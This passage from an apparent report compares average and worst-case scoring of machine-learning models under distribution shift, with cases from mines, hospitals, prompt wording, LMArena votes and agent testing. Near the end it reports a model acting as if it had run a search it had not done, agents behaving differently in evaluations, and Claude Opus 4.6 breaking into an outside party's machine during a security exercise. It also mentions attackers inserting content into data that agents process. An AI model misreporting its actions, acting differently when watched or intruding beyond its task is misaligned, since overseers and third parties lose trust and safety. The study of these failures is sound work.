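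Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. Suppose the shift moves $\mu$ to $a\mu+b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes $\sigma$ to $c\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

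$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before}) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the shift's. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ and every classifier lies close to a line with slope $a/c$. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5% and one with 90% drops to about 81.5%, so their order stays the same.

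This argument assumes the shift is unrelated to the models. If an adversary picks $\Delta$ after seeing a classifier, the cosine can be as low as $-1$, and two models with equal averages can perform very differently under the shift. The average should therefore rank models better under an accidental shift than under one that targets their weaknesses. Pretraining can raise a model above the line, because the extra data may contain information about $\Delta$.

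### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception comes from medicine. Miller's team trained models to spot tumours in small patches of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, though training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it. A developer with only the test average could have chosen a model that was no better than chance at the new hospital. The team didn't compute a worst-case score, so it is unclear whether one would have helped. Reweighting the old slides can't create a new stain, but comparing each model's accuracy across the original hospitals might have exposed the models that depend on staining.

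Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of correlations as the photographs gave 0.93, which fits the Gaussian explanation.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with nuisance features (parts of the input that have no bearing on the answer) are enough to make test accuracy and accuracy after a shift negatively correlated. Choosing the model with the best test average then tends to select a worse one for deployment. They prove a lower bound on the error after a shift for linear classifiers under these conditions.

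A high correlation can also be misleading. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how models that collapsed during training can produce a linear trend that seems to predict performance under shift. A few failed models that score badly everywhere will make any test look informative, even if it can't rank the models someone might deploy.

Some methods use unlabelled data from the new conditions to predict how well a model will perform there, for example by checking how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of these methods. On seven categories of pictures, five methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 between predicted and actual performance. The methods failed when group shares changed and the groups came from strong spurious correlations, such as a background that usually goes with one label. A worst-case score over groups should be most useful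 in these cases, provided the evaluator has named the right groups.

### Phones in a mine

The most detailed recent case of a test average failing comes from two mines in Germany. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to locate a person underground using a smartphone's magnetic sensor, since ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field differently at each spot. For each location, they measured precision, the share of predictions of that location that are right, then averaged it over all locations, so higher is better.

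In the older mine, they trained 112 configurations of the network three times each, first with the recordings split at random, then with one phone held out, and then with both a phone and a person held out. They returned 34 months later with a newer phone and tested the unchanged models. By then only 42 of the 95 trained locations (counting each walking direction separately) were accessible.

| Test | Median precision |
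|---|---|
| Random split | 0.99 |
| New phone | 0.80 |
| New person and phone | 0.53 |
| 34 months later, on the 42 remaining locations | about 0.34 |

The random split overstated a configuration's precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. It also ranked the configurations badly, with a rank correlation of 0.33 with the new-phone test and 0.30 with the new-person test. Even these correlations came entirely from 16 configurations that used only magnetic field strength and failed everywhere. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations with a random-split precision above 0.95, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so configurations with higher random-split precision tended to do worse on a new phone or person.

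Much of this comes from the random split rather than from averaging. The networks read windows of up to 700 consecutive measurements, and two windows of that length that start one measurement apart share 99.86% of their content. A random split therefore puts near copies of the test cases into the training data. Widening the step between windows from 2 measurements to 100 lowered random-split precision by a median of 0.26, although some of that drop came from having less training data. An average over separate walks by the same people with the same phones would have been a fairer comparison, but the study does not include one.

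Holding out a phone and then a person gives a short list of plausible distributions, and the worst result, 0.53, was for a new person. This was much closer to the later result than the random split was, but still too optimistic. Some of the remaining gap comes from the retest, because the markers in the mine had disappeared and the team had to reconstruct their positions. A prediction could therefore count as wrong because a boundary had moved.

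The new-person test also ranked different ways of presenting the sensor data to the network well. The study's published medians cover eight of these, and their order in that test has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with their order 34 months later. In the random split, the four versions that included the phone's tilt ranked highest. After 34 months, those four scored at most 0.36, while the best version, which did not include tilt, scored 0.42. The agreement between the new-person test and the retest is less surprising because the person who carried the phone in the retest was the one the researchers had held out before.

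Platte and colleagues base their deployment recommendation on the precision that 95% of repeated trainings exceed. This guards against an unlucky training run. In one configuration, 34 of 77 runs collapsed, although the mean over all runs was far above chance. But this measure isn't a worst case over distributions, and it didn't protect against the shift. For a stable configuration trained 299 times, the precision that 95% of runs exceeded was 0.95 with a new phone and 0.39 after 34 months.

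### Sepsis at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues provide the best example of a worst-case score that matched the level of loss. They trained a model to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on one hospital's emergency-department records. A second hospital had similar patients, but its doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The researchers estimated the worst-case loss at the first hospital, letting test ordering change but holding age, other demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed.

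At a subpopulation fraction of 39%, the worst-case subpopulation had a test-ordering rate of 23%, the same as the second hospital's. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was almost equal to the worst-case accuracy at that fraction, and well inside the 95% interval.

This forecast of the level succeeded, but the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the fraction. A developer who didn't know that rate would have had a curve of worst cases and no way to tell which point to use. A worst case is also only a limit, so a close match suggests that the second hospital happened to order its extra tests in nearly the most harmful way. Even doubling the ordering rate lowered accuracy only slightly, so the first hospital's average was also close. Accuracy is a weak measure here, since only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed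 it would be right 97.9% of the time.

The experiment can't show whether the score ranks models correctly, because the team tested only one model at the second hospital. They had also trained a version meant to be insensitive to test ordering. Its worst-case performance at the first hospital was better, significantly so for subpopulations of 10% or less, but they didn't test it at the second.

### Two studies without later data

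The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin can vary tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues compared four ways of predicting it for 4,788 patients: linear regression, ridge regression (a variant that keeps the coefficients small), and two methods that combine many decision trees. They measured each model's loss on its worst subpopulations, which could depend on everything known about a patient and be as small as 5% of the total, roughly the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. But the four models scored about the same at every subpopulation size, so the worst-case score was no reason to replace the simplest one. The study had no data from later patients, so it can't show whether a sixfold rise is realistic.

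Blanchet and colleagues score a model by the smallest perturbation that raises its loss to a set level. They applied this score to predictions of income, public health insurance and death from COVID-19. On the income data, a network trained to resist corrupted inputs was the most stable when the perturbation could corrupt inputs, and one trained to give more weight to high-loss cases was the most stable when the perturbation could only reweight cases. These results are reassuring about the calculation, but each method did best on the kind of perturbation it was built for.

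The team also measured how sensitive two ordinary models, a neural network and logistic regression, were to changes in single features. In all three tasks, the model with the higher average accuracy was also less sensitive, so both criteria would have led to the same choice. But the analysis also found that both income models were unusually sensitive to whether the records listed a person as American Indian, a weakness that the average hid. The neural network's accuracy was 72% for the racial group it handled worst, compared with 82% overall. Altering that feature during training greatly improved accuracy for the worst group.

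All of these tests used only the original data. The COVID-19 records came from ten weeks in Brazil in 2020, and the income and insurance records came only from California. The survey behind the California records covers every US state, so the team could have tested its rankings on another state, but it didn't report doing so.

### Tables and conditional shift

Most of the worst cases above reweight the test data and keep the loss on each kind of case fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that in real shifts in tabular data, this loss often changes too. They examined natural shifts in five datasets with 86,000 model configurations, and the most common kind was conditional shift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. They warn that earlier findings about which algorithms do well may not hold under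 such shifts, because the usual benchmarks concentrate on changes in the inputs.

A recent audit of a fake-news detector shows what this does to a worst-case score. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), the detector did almost perfectly on a random split and much worse on topics missing from its training data. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The target class also became rarer. The published precision, class shares and share of target articles caught are enough to work out the error rates:

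| | Random split | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the target class | 46% | 12% |
| Target articles missed | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Other articles wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| All errors | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The worst-case error over all possible class shares would have been 1.2%, for a mix made up entirely of target articles. That is hardly better than the test average of 0.9% as a forecast of the actual 5.4%. The change in class shares was large and easy to foresee, but overall error rose because the error rates within each class rose, and these were held fixed across the set of distributions. The detector beat logistic regression on the random split and also on new topics, where its F1 score was 0.81 against 0.70.

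*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports similar results across 15 tasks. On its sepsis task, seven methods, three of them robust, all had an error rate of 1.2% before the shift. Afterwards, six had 7.5% and one, an ordinary method based on decision trees, had 7.2%. On its unemployment task, most methods had an error rate of about 3% before the shift and 4% after. The exception, a robust method that protects the worse-off class, had the highest error rate both before (5.3%) and after (7.4%). The test average before the shift ranked the methods about as well as the small differences allowed, but it did not predict the sixfold rise in error on sepsis.

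Robust training has generally gained little on real shifts. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the special methods on a range of image datasets. Li and colleagues note the same for the satellite images. In a 2025 revision of their study, Liu and colleagues report that practical choices, such as how engineers tune a method, matter more than which set of distributions it uses or how large the set is. Jeon, Choi and colleagues used over 100,000 trained models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of original and shifted data (*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, 2025). Simple alterations of the training images gave the best results overall.

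These results concern training, not scoring, but they suggest that the commonly used sets of distributions leave out much of what changes in practice. If the real shift usually lay inside the set, lowering the worst expected loss over the set should have lowered the loss observed later more often than it did. Poor optimisation could also explain some of the disappointing results.

Jeon and colleagues also found that models that perform better under one shift tend to perform better under others. In the mine, the configurations ranked similarly on the new-phone and new-person tests, with a correlation of 0.82 even without the failed ones, although both tests held out a phone. An evaluator who can't specify the coming shift may therefore still learn something about how models will rank under it by collecting test data from one or two real changes of device, site or year.

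## Worst-case scoring of language models and agents

Most of the models that researchers tested on real shifts did one job, such as classifying satellite images or diagnosing sepsis. A general-purpose language model does many, so its average score depends on the evaluator's choice of task mix, prompt wording, human judges, and number of attempts per task. An evaluator can treat any of these as the distribution and report the worst case over it instead of the average. Most of these studies report accuracy or win rates rather than loss, so higher is better.

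### The mix of tasks

A benchmark average can come mostly from one kind of question. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measure how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They find the parts by clustering questions on which the model predicts similar answers. If part $i$ has share $w_i$ and accuracy $a_i$, and $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, the part gets a weight

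$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\Big)$$

where $b$ reflects the typical spread of the accuracies. Their measure, HARMONY, is the entropy of these weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Parts with accuracy far from the average get almost no weight, which usually lowers the entropy.

The researchers computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, removing more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, changed substantially, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable. So the average on some benchmarks depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the designers happened to include.

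HARMONY can't replace a worst-case score, because it sometimes rises when a model gets worse. When the parts are the accounting assistant's three kinds of request, model A scores 0.54 and model B, whose performance is more even, scores 0.61. But if A failed on every tax question instead of 20% of them, its HARMONY would rise to 0.62. This happens because tax questions already have almost no weight, and the lower average brings the weights of the other two kinds closer together. A worst-case expectation can't improve when a model gets worse, because it satisfies the monotonicity axiom. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a check on whether an average represents the whole benchmark, not as a measure of robustness to outside shifts.

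### The wording of prompts

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the wording of benchmark questions in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. They added typos, padded prompts with stray characters, inserted extra context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. Human annotators and a language model judged that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information.

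The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
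| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. For example, the worst typos lowered GPT-5's score by 2.8 points more than Claude's, which would erase any smaller GPT-5 lead. GPT-5 might be less fragile with its normal amount of reasoning.

The team also split the variation in each model's results into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. It would account for half if, for example, a model with 80% accuracy always got 64% of the questions right, always got 4% wrong, and got each of the other 32% right with half of the wordings.

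The worst-case losses probably overestimate the loss after deployment. Each is the highest of several noisy results, which exaggerates it, and it assumes that every user makes the same kind of change. Real traffic contains both typos and clean text, so the loss should lie between the loss on clean text and the worst-case loss.

### Choosing a prompt by its worst group

Developers can also search for the instruction wording that gets the best results from a model. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) runs this search using a worst case instead of the average. One language model writes candidate instructions, and ChatGPT follows them on validation questions. A statistical model then predicts which candidates would still do well if the task weights shifted within a radius of 0.1. Across 32 tasks, mean accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 71.9% for the same search using averages. Accuracy was higher on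 18 tasks and lower on 6.

These results are weak evidence for the worst-case objective. The score for rewriting text in a formal style rises from 61% to 85–90% in the abstract, but from 63% to 68% in the results section. Each task had only 20 validation questions, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of almost 10 points. The experiment also doesn't match the theory. The paper defines its set as a KL ball around the distribution of individual questions, scored right or wrong. By the theorem of Hu and colleagues, the worst case over that set would rank instructions the same way as the average. The algorithm avoids this by reweighting whole tasks, within what the paper describes as a Wasserstein ball.

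In November 2026, Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined what such gains measure. They used the model Gemma 3 12B to compare an original prompt $S_0$ with prompts from several optimisers and with one-line edits that only made the original stricter or more lenient. Their measure for each group $g$ is balanced accuracy, $\mathrm{BA}_g$, which is the average of the accuracies on "yes" cases and "no" cases. The number that studies usually report is

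$$\max_i\Big[\min_g \mathrm{BA}_g(S_i) - \min_g \mathrm{BA}_g(S_0)\Big]$$

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the comment toxic? | Do two sentences contradict each other? | Is the comment toxic? |
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst group's accuracy, original prompt | 66.5% | 83.8% | 72.1% |

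On CivilComments, the best prompt raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 points, which is less than chance alone would be expected to produce. The researchers resampled the test cases 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gain on the resampled cases and recorded the largest difference. That difference averaged 2.7 points, which is the gain to expect from the best prompt if no prompt were better than the original.

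On multilingual toxicity, by contrast, the worst-group score understated an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by a significant 6.1 points. German accuracy fell slightly, within noise, and German became the worst language, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. A developer looking only at that number might have discarded a prompt that helped Amharic speakers.

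The gain on MultiNLI was larger than chance could explain. However, when the researchers divided the same examples into ten random groups, the average effect was the same but the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero, because smaller groups gave noisier estimates.

Four optimised prompts significantly helped the originally worst group on Gemma, but none of them significantly helped it on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two did significant harm on at least one of those models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt helps a weak group should therefore name the group in advance, track its accuracy separately from the minimum, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

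### The people who judge

For open-ended tasks, such as writing or giving advice, evaluators often have people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The public leaderboard LMArena collects such votes and combines them into one ranking. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, ask what happens when different groups of voters prefer different models. Their method produces a lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the models.

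The votes form a matrix $M$. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that model $i$ won against model $j$ minus the share it lost, so its win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 M_{ij}$. The standard method, the maximal lottery, picks the probabilities $p$ that do best against the strongest rival lottery $q$:

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

The value is always zero, so no rival can beat the maximal lottery more than half the time. This holds even if voters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a cycle that no ranking can express.

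But the maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes, as an example from the paper shows. The table gives the win rate of the model named first.

| Comparison | English prompts | Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 80% | 80% |
| Y against Z | 80% | 80% |
| X against Z | 80% | 20% |

The maximal lottery always chooses X if 51% of the prompts are in English. If 49% are, it chooses Y 1% of the time and splits the rest about evenly between X and Z. An evaluator who always chooses X wins only 20% of the time against Z on Spanish prompts.

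The robust lottery maximises its worst result over both rivals and a set of possible voter mixes. If any mix of the two languages is possible, it chooses X two-thirds of the time, Y one-third, and Z never. Its win rate is at least 40% against every model in both languages. It includes Y, even though voters in both languages prefer X to Y, because Y does well against Z, the only model that beats X in Spanish.

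### The linear program

Finding the robust lottery looks difficult, because it involves a maximum over lotteries and a minimum over both rivals and voter mixes. Khalaf and colleagues turn it into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Let $w_{0,k}$ be group $k$'s share of the votes, and let up to a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight move between groups. The average margin of lottery $p$ over a single rival $a$ in group $k$ is $s_{a,k}=\sum_i p_i M^{(k)}_{ia}$, where $M^{(k)}$ is the matrix for that group. Only single rivals matter, because a mixture of rivals can't do better than the best model in it. The program is to maximise $t$ subject to three conditions for every rival $a$ and group $k$:

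$$\begin{aligned} t &\le \mu_a - 2\rho\lambda_a + \sum_k w_{0,k}\,\gamma_{a,k} \\ \mu_a + \gamma_{a,k} &\le s_{a,k} \\ -\lambda_a &\le \gamma_{a,k} \le \lambda_a \end{aligned}$$

The solver also chooses $p$, whose entries must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the helper variables $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

The margin $t$ is guaranteed for every allowed mix $w$. By the middle condition, the lottery's margin over $a$ under $w$ is at least $\mu_a+\sum_k w_k\gamma_{a,k}$. The absolute differences between $w$ and $w_0$ add up to at most $2\rho$, and no $\gamma_{a,k}$ exceeds $\lambda_a$ in absolute value, so changing the mix from $w_0$ to $w$ lowers the sum by at most $2\rho\lambda_a$. This gives the top condition. By linear programming duality, the best helper variables make this bound exact, so the solver finds the true worst case. With 23 models and four languages, there are only 162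 unknowns. Users can add other linear conditions, such as a limit on average cost.

### Four models instead of one

The researchers applied this to 37,109 LMArena votes from April to July 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. The standard method put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mix of languages was allowed, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, widening the set of allowed language mixes raised the win rate for the worst-served languages and slightly lowered it for the best-served ones. It also shrank the gap between the overall win rates on the original and held-back votes from about 6 points to 2.

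However, much of the apparent disagreement between languages could be noise. There are 253 pairs of models and only 2,565 Chinese votes, or about ten per pair, so the win rate for a typical pair has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The five most disputed pairs had only 5 to 30 votes in each language other than English, and choosing the most disputed pairs exaggerates the disagreement further.

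The paper gives a formula for choosing $\rho$ from the data, which yields about 0.025 for this dataset at 95% confidence. But the formula covers only sampling error in the languages' shares and treats the win rates within each language as exact. The choice to allow any mix of languages, which produced the four-model lottery, has to be based on a judgement about future users.

A company may also do better than a single lottery for all languages, because it can see the language of each prompt and choose a model for each language separately. In the example with X, Y and Z, a separate maximal lottery for each language would guarantee a 50% win rate instead of 40%. The robust lottery is most useful when the groups differ in ways that the company can't observe or shouldn't act on. Another of the paper's datasets, which groups voters by ethnicity, is closer to this case.

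### Success on every run

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. It may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even on the same task with the same wording. Two common measures are pass@k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ runs, and pass^k, the share on which it succeeds in all $k$ runs.

If the mix of tasks is fixed but an adversary picks which of the $k$ runs counts for each task, the expected failure rate can be as high as 1 − pass^k. The most favorable choice of runs gives the lowest rate, 1 − pass@k. The table compares two invented agents with the same average over five runs.

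| Agent | Average success | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average is the right forecast for someone who runs each task once, but a firm that repeats the same task every day needs to know how often all the runs succeed. The firm may prefer the agent in the bottom row because it can learn which tasks not to give that agent.

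The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from a group at Princeton University, report a substantial gap between the two measures for every model tested. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled technical faults well, but superficial paraphrases of the instructions affected some agents much more than others. Choosing an agent by its average score could therefore mean choosing a less consistent one.

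### What developers do

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. The document describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing on a specific input. This defines the loss on one case, and any wider claim about safety depends on which inputs the evaluation contains.

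In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, Anthropic asks for cases at several levels of severity, with results that evaluators can break out by level, and for variation in region and language where relevant. Conversations should resemble real use, often over several turns, and take place in the product that the claim is about. As a rough minimum, Anthropic suggests 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. That is enough to estimate an average but not to score many groups separately. If 1,000 questions cover ten languages equally, each language gets only 100.

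Under the guidance, evaluators should report results by severity but need not report a worst-case score. The guidance also recommends running each evaluation several times and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces noise but would give the two agents in the table above the same result. An evaluator could report pass^k from the same runs.

Developers also try to make the test distribution more like real use. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that helps developers build tests for their applications. It looks for examples first in records of real use, then in bug reports, then in cases the developer writes by hand, and only then generates artificial ones. Martin warns that real traffic may be too easy, because users tend to try what they expect to work.

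Martin also warns against filling a test with the current model's failures. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one 10% of the time, so the new model looks far safer even though both fail equally often across all requests.

The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before release. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank uses the simulation as a screen and bases release decisions on live results with customers. This makes sense because a batch of 100 conversations without a failure is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

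### A better distribution or a wider set

OpenAI has the most detailed results on the first approach. It announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started to replay past conversations with new models, alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For misbehaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, barely better than chance. The result rests on at most 27 comparisons, but it fits Martin's warning about tests built from an old model's failures.

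The replays were most useful when behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less.

In the worst forecast, the replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which made the model behave differently in the same conversation. The change in the mix of conversations alone had at most a 2.5-fold effect, so only an implausibly large set of mixes would have covered the 21-fold error.

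Copying the surroundings faithfully is even harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools that OpenAI's coding agents use, then tested whether a second model could tell real continuations from simulated ones. With a basic simulation, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulation could draw on the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access.

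Hand-built tests can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, perhaps because of how they interpreted the tests' purpose. Taking the worst result over several such tests would make the forecast even more pessimistic.

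Replays can also miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the weights. The accounting developer could similarly run extra tests on tax questions. Neither this method nor a worst case over reweighted conversations covers abilities that the old conversations never used, so those abilities need separate tests.

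Past traffic can also supply a realistic ambiguity set. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. An evaluator could replay each week's conversations with the new model and report the worst week's rate alongside the overall average. The average would serve as the forecast, and the worst week would show how much ordinary changes in traffic could raise the rate, provided each week had enough conversations to limit noise.

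## Why the set is hard to specify for deployed systems

Replaying each week's past conversations gives an evaluator a realistic set of distributions if next year's changes resemble last year's. To cover other changes, the evaluator has to widen the set, which can lead to a worse choice of model. Suppose the set contains every mix of requests in which no kind more than doubles its share. Model B then has the better worst case, failing on 3.2% of requests against model A's 4.4%, so the developer releases B. If the traffic turns out to be 85% look-ups, 13% drafting and 2% tax questions, B fails on 3.04% of requests and A would have failed on 1.77%, a difference of 1.3 points. At A's worst mix, B's failure rate is 1.2 points lower than A's. Both mixes are in the set, so B is the better choice only if mixes like A's worst one are likely enough, which is hard to know for a deployed system.

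### A radius without a unit

An accountant could have an opinion on whether tax questions will more than double, but few people have a similar intuition about a KL radius. If tax questions disappear and the other two kinds keep their relative sizes, the KL divergence from the test mix is about 0.05, and A's failure rate falls to 1.8%. If tax questions instead rise from 5% to 13%, the divergence is about the same, but A's failure rate rises to 4.2%.

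The divergence also depends on how finely the developer sorts the requests. Suppose tax questions double to 10% of requests because one of ten equally common tax topics becomes eleven times as common. The divergence for this same change in traffic is 0.02 if the developer counts three kinds of request, and 0.08 if they count each tax topic as its own kind.

Li and colleagues complain that earlier work modelled its sets "after mathematical convenience", which makes them hard to interpret. Choosing a set by convention is no better. In US hiring, a common rule treats a selection process as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces this threshold to legal precedent and tradition, and notes that no evidence shows it works better than 70% or 90%. An α of 5% or a radius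 of 0.1 could become standard in the same way.

### What the test data cannot show

Reweighting can't add cases the test never contained. Suppose the accounting assistant gains a payroll connector, and payroll requests make up 8% of later traffic. If the other kinds of request keep their relative shares, A's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 10.5%, depending on how well it handles payroll. New cases can also be new combinations of familiar conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a file is missing or a customer is angry, combine in more than a million ways, and most test sets will contain only a small fraction of those combinations.

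An evaluator who reads the logs can at least notice payroll requests. A conditional shift may leave the logs exactly as they were. Mukundan and colleagues give the reason in one equation, written here for requests $x$ and outcomes $y$:

$$p_q(x,y) = p(x)\,q(y\mid x)$$

Every possible rule $q$ for the outcomes gives a joint distribution with the same $p(x)$, so an evaluator who knew the distribution of requests perfectly still couldn't tell which rule is true. If a new tax law changes the right answers, A's failure rate on tax questions could be anything from 0 to 100%, and its overall rate anything from 1.7% to 6.7%. More requests without checked answers would not narrow these ranges. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in epidemiology, where a given number of recorded cases may reflect many infections that doctors rarely detect or fewer that they usually detect.

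Such changes seem to be common even where people try to prevent them. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same social-science experiments. It predicted each site's result from another site's, after adjusting for differences in the participants' age, gender, education and similar traits. Its 95% intervals contained the actual result much less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites.

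### When the release changes the traffic

Users react to how well a system works. Li and colleagues mention earlier work on feedback loops, in which a system serves a small group badly and its members leave. Suppose each customer makes one request a month, and customers whose request fails never make that kind of request again. After six months with model A, tax questions have fallen from 5% of traffic to 1.5%, and the overall failure rate has fallen from 2.7% to 2.0%, even though the model is just as bad at tax as before. An evaluator who builds next year's set around this traffic would understate the tax problem.

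An attacker who finds a request that works can send it thousands of times, so a cap on the density ratio offers little protection. Lin and colleagues add that attackers can insert content into a model's outputs and into the data agents process, which corrupts the records evaluators later rely on.

An agent can also change its own situation. In September 2026, Anthropic described a security exercise from January that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 changed from what the designers had built. The model had to break into a target machine, but it accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to abort seven more times later in the run. It also reached an outside party's machine and broke into it.

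### Choosing the set to choose the winner

A company selling model A might prefer to group tax questions with look-ups under the reasonable-sounding name "questions". A fails on 2.3% of this combined group and B on 3.1%. If neither group's share can more than double, A's worst case falls from 4.4% to 3.1%, the same as B's. The drop comes entirely from the new grouping, since the models, test results and limit on growth are unchanged.

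Outsiders often can't check such choices. Lin and colleagues observe that a system's operator usually has the fullest records of its use and a stake in the result. One analysis of Waymo's driverless cars compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The analysis needed mileage data that public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and independent replication where possible, though they don't conclude that operators' evaluations are invalid.

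### Waymo and the closed lanes

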